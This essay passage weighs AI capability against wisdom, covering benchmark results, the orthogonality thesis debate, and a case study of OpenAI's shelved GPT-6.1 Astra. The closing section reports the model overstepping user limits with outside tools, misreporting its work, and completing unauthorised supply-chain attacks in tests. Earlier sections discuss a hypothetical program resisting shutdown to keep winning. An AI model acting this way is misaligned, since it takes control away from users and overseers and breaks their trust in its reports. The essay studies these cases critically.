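GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has a far more uneven record than a person does. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, some at research level. Most people could not solve any problem in that tier.

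The positions are closer to the reverse on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of benchmarks that Chollet started. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up it uses to compare models from different companies.

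In another set-up, on the same day, Astra scored 99.9%. The set-ups differed in the software around the model, and the second used features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model as it works. Whether Astra still has a weakness here depends on whether that software counts as part of the system. The higher score is probably more relevant to predicting what machines will do in the world, where they can use such software, provided it works as well on other tasks. The lower score is more relevant to claims about the model's own ability to learn.

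When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep some advantages may still come true, but a particular advantage can apparently disappear within months. This may be partly because a published benchmark gives every laboratory a target, and many human abilities have no benchmark.

Uneven ability also matters less when a system can choose its tasks. A commenter on the 2025 blog post predicts that AI systems will still do some things that look incredibly dumb, but will learn to avoid what they are bad at, much as people switch on the light before entering a dark room. The commenter adds that a system attempting something really big would still be hindered by its weak points. That seems right, since running a country would involve many more kinds of task than winning at chess.

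### Comparing machines with groups of people

Some critics think it is a mistake to compare machines with individuals. No single person could build an airliner or run a vaccine programme. People do these things in companies, universities and governments, with libraries and instruments. A machine that was better than every individual engineer might still be worse than Boeing at building airliners, in which case it would not have surpassed humans in the way that matters for control of the world. Davis has something like this in mind when he doubts that a machine could outsmart "the united efforts of eight billion people".

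Machines can form groups too, so it is unfair to compare a team of people with one machine working alone. A company with one capable AI system can run thousands of copies of it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI said more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in an incident in which its systems targeted Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. But copies of one system may share the same blind spots, while people usually differ in what they overlook.

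Another version of the objection is that people will always use machines themselves, and that a person with a machine will beat a machine alone. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* mocks both this argument and the appeal to human groups. Humans and machines together will always be larger than machines alone, but the humans may add very little. If a machine weighs 400 tonnes and its operator 70 kilograms, the pair is about 0.02% heavier than the machine.

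In tasks that depend on skill, adding a person to a machine can even make the results worse. A good doctor who overrules a better diagnostic program will sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. People improve a team's results only while they can do something the machine can't, or can tell when the machine is wrong.

The objection raises the standard for some predictions. A machine that was better than any individual at most jobs might put people out of work, but to overpower everyone it would have to defeat organisations that control armies, power stations and courts, and that would be using AI themselves. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still lose to such organisations, because the definition doesn't require it to beat them.

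### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

According to the argument from wisdom, machines may become far more intelligent than people, but that would not make them wise. Bostrom's account of the danger from such machines includes a very similar idea, the *orthogonality thesis*, which he defends in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could therefore be superb at planning and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

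The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that this thesis doesn't fit with the rest of the case for danger. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it could end our species.

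They accept both premises, but in different senses of "intelligence". To escape our control, a machine would need *general intelligence* like ours, but greater, and ours lets us reconsider our goals. Only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given end, is compatible with any goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

As an illustration, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. But these people also suppose that it could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary, because a program that can reason about its own power supply should also be able to question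 its goal. An adult playing chess with a young child does this easily, and may let the child win.

Häggström replies that a machine can consider any thought a person can and still reject it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps the goal. It would change, however, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy all its paperclips unless it did, because changing would then lead to more paperclips. If it gave up paperclips because ecosystems were worthier, that would show paperclips had never been its final goal.

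Häggström seems right that breadth alone does not make a machine question its goals. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But their general uses her far wider view only to win the war, and never asks whether it is worth winning.

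His reply is nearly true by definition for a machine with one fixed final goal. It is less informative about language models, because nobody writes a single goal into them. Training gives them a mixture of tendencies that even their developers understand poorly. Such a system might revise some of its aims in light of others, as people do, though the changes might not be for the better. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover and act on, superintelligent machines might be safer than Bostrom fears. Häggström treats that possibility as unsettled.

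The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it can't show that a badly motivated superintelligence is likely. Müller and Cannon say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. They also admit they may be wrong somewhere, and think the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Intelligent but not wise

The argument from wisdom conflicts with the reassurance in Müller and Cannon's reply. They hope that great intelligence would include the ability to reflect on goals and correct them, which is a large part of wisdom. But if intelligence can grow without wisdom, as the argument from wisdom claims, we lose one of the better reasons to expect a superintelligent machine to behave well.

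Calling a machine "intelligent but not wise" does not refute a forecast that it will outdo people at science, planning and persuasion. If the forecast is correct, the machine's lack of wisdom makes the outlook worse, because poor judgment does more harm when combined with greater ability, just as a foolish driver is more dangerous in a lorry than on a bicycle.

Davis thinks a machine this capable would at least understand right and wrong, because to manipulate people well it would have to know what they consider moral. He finds it hard to see why engineers couldn't then get it to follow that morality. He suggests naming a group of admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine has read, and telling it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

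MIRI answers that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. A con artist, for example, can know that his victims value loyalty without being loyal to them. Knowing what people value would make Davis's instruction easier for a machine to follow, but the machine would also need to be disposed to follow it.

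People also might not welcome a machine that reflected on its goals and found better ones. Davis would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered ethics for itself, because the latter might conclude that humans are vermin and replace them with a worthier species. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it. So whether a wise machine would be safe depends partly on whether its idea of a good outcome includes human survival.

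The argument from wisdom is a bigger problem for hopeful predictions. Davis quotes Bostrom as saying that if superintelligence went well, it would virtually eliminate natural threats such as asteroid impacts, and would also remove the risk of war. Deflecting an asteroid is mainly a matter of finding the means, once people agree that they don't want it to hit. Preventing war also involves deciding what each side is owed, and skill at physics or programming is little evidence of good judgment about that.

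### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model was more capable than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It would carry on without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools or services, even when that could be unsafe.

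The model was also less reliable about telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest the same. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

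If the written reasoning reflects what the system was doing, the system identified the relevant limit but did not act on it. This is close to the gap MIRI describes between understanding a standard and acting on it. However, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the institute warns that the model may have behaved differently because it detected that the exercise was a simulation.

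GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly clear example of capability rising while reliable conduct declined, a possibility asserted in the second step of the argument from wisdom. It doesn't show that capability caused the decline. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI still had to find the root cause, and that it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour. If that works, the next version will combine capability with reliable conduct.

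A single tendency may have produced both results. A model trained to push through obstacles will finish more tasks, but it may also treat a user's limits as obstacles. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to find the right balance between persistence and staying within scope. One model isn't enough to show whether this trade-off is unavoidable or just difficult to manage. Most of the evidence also comes from newspaper accounts of OpenAI's own tests, without figures that outsiders could check.

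Following instructions is also different from being wise. The colonel who refused an immoral order would have scored badly on a test of whether he did only what he was authorised to do. But he would have told his superiors what he had done, so GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to report its work accurately is harder to excuse as independent judgment.
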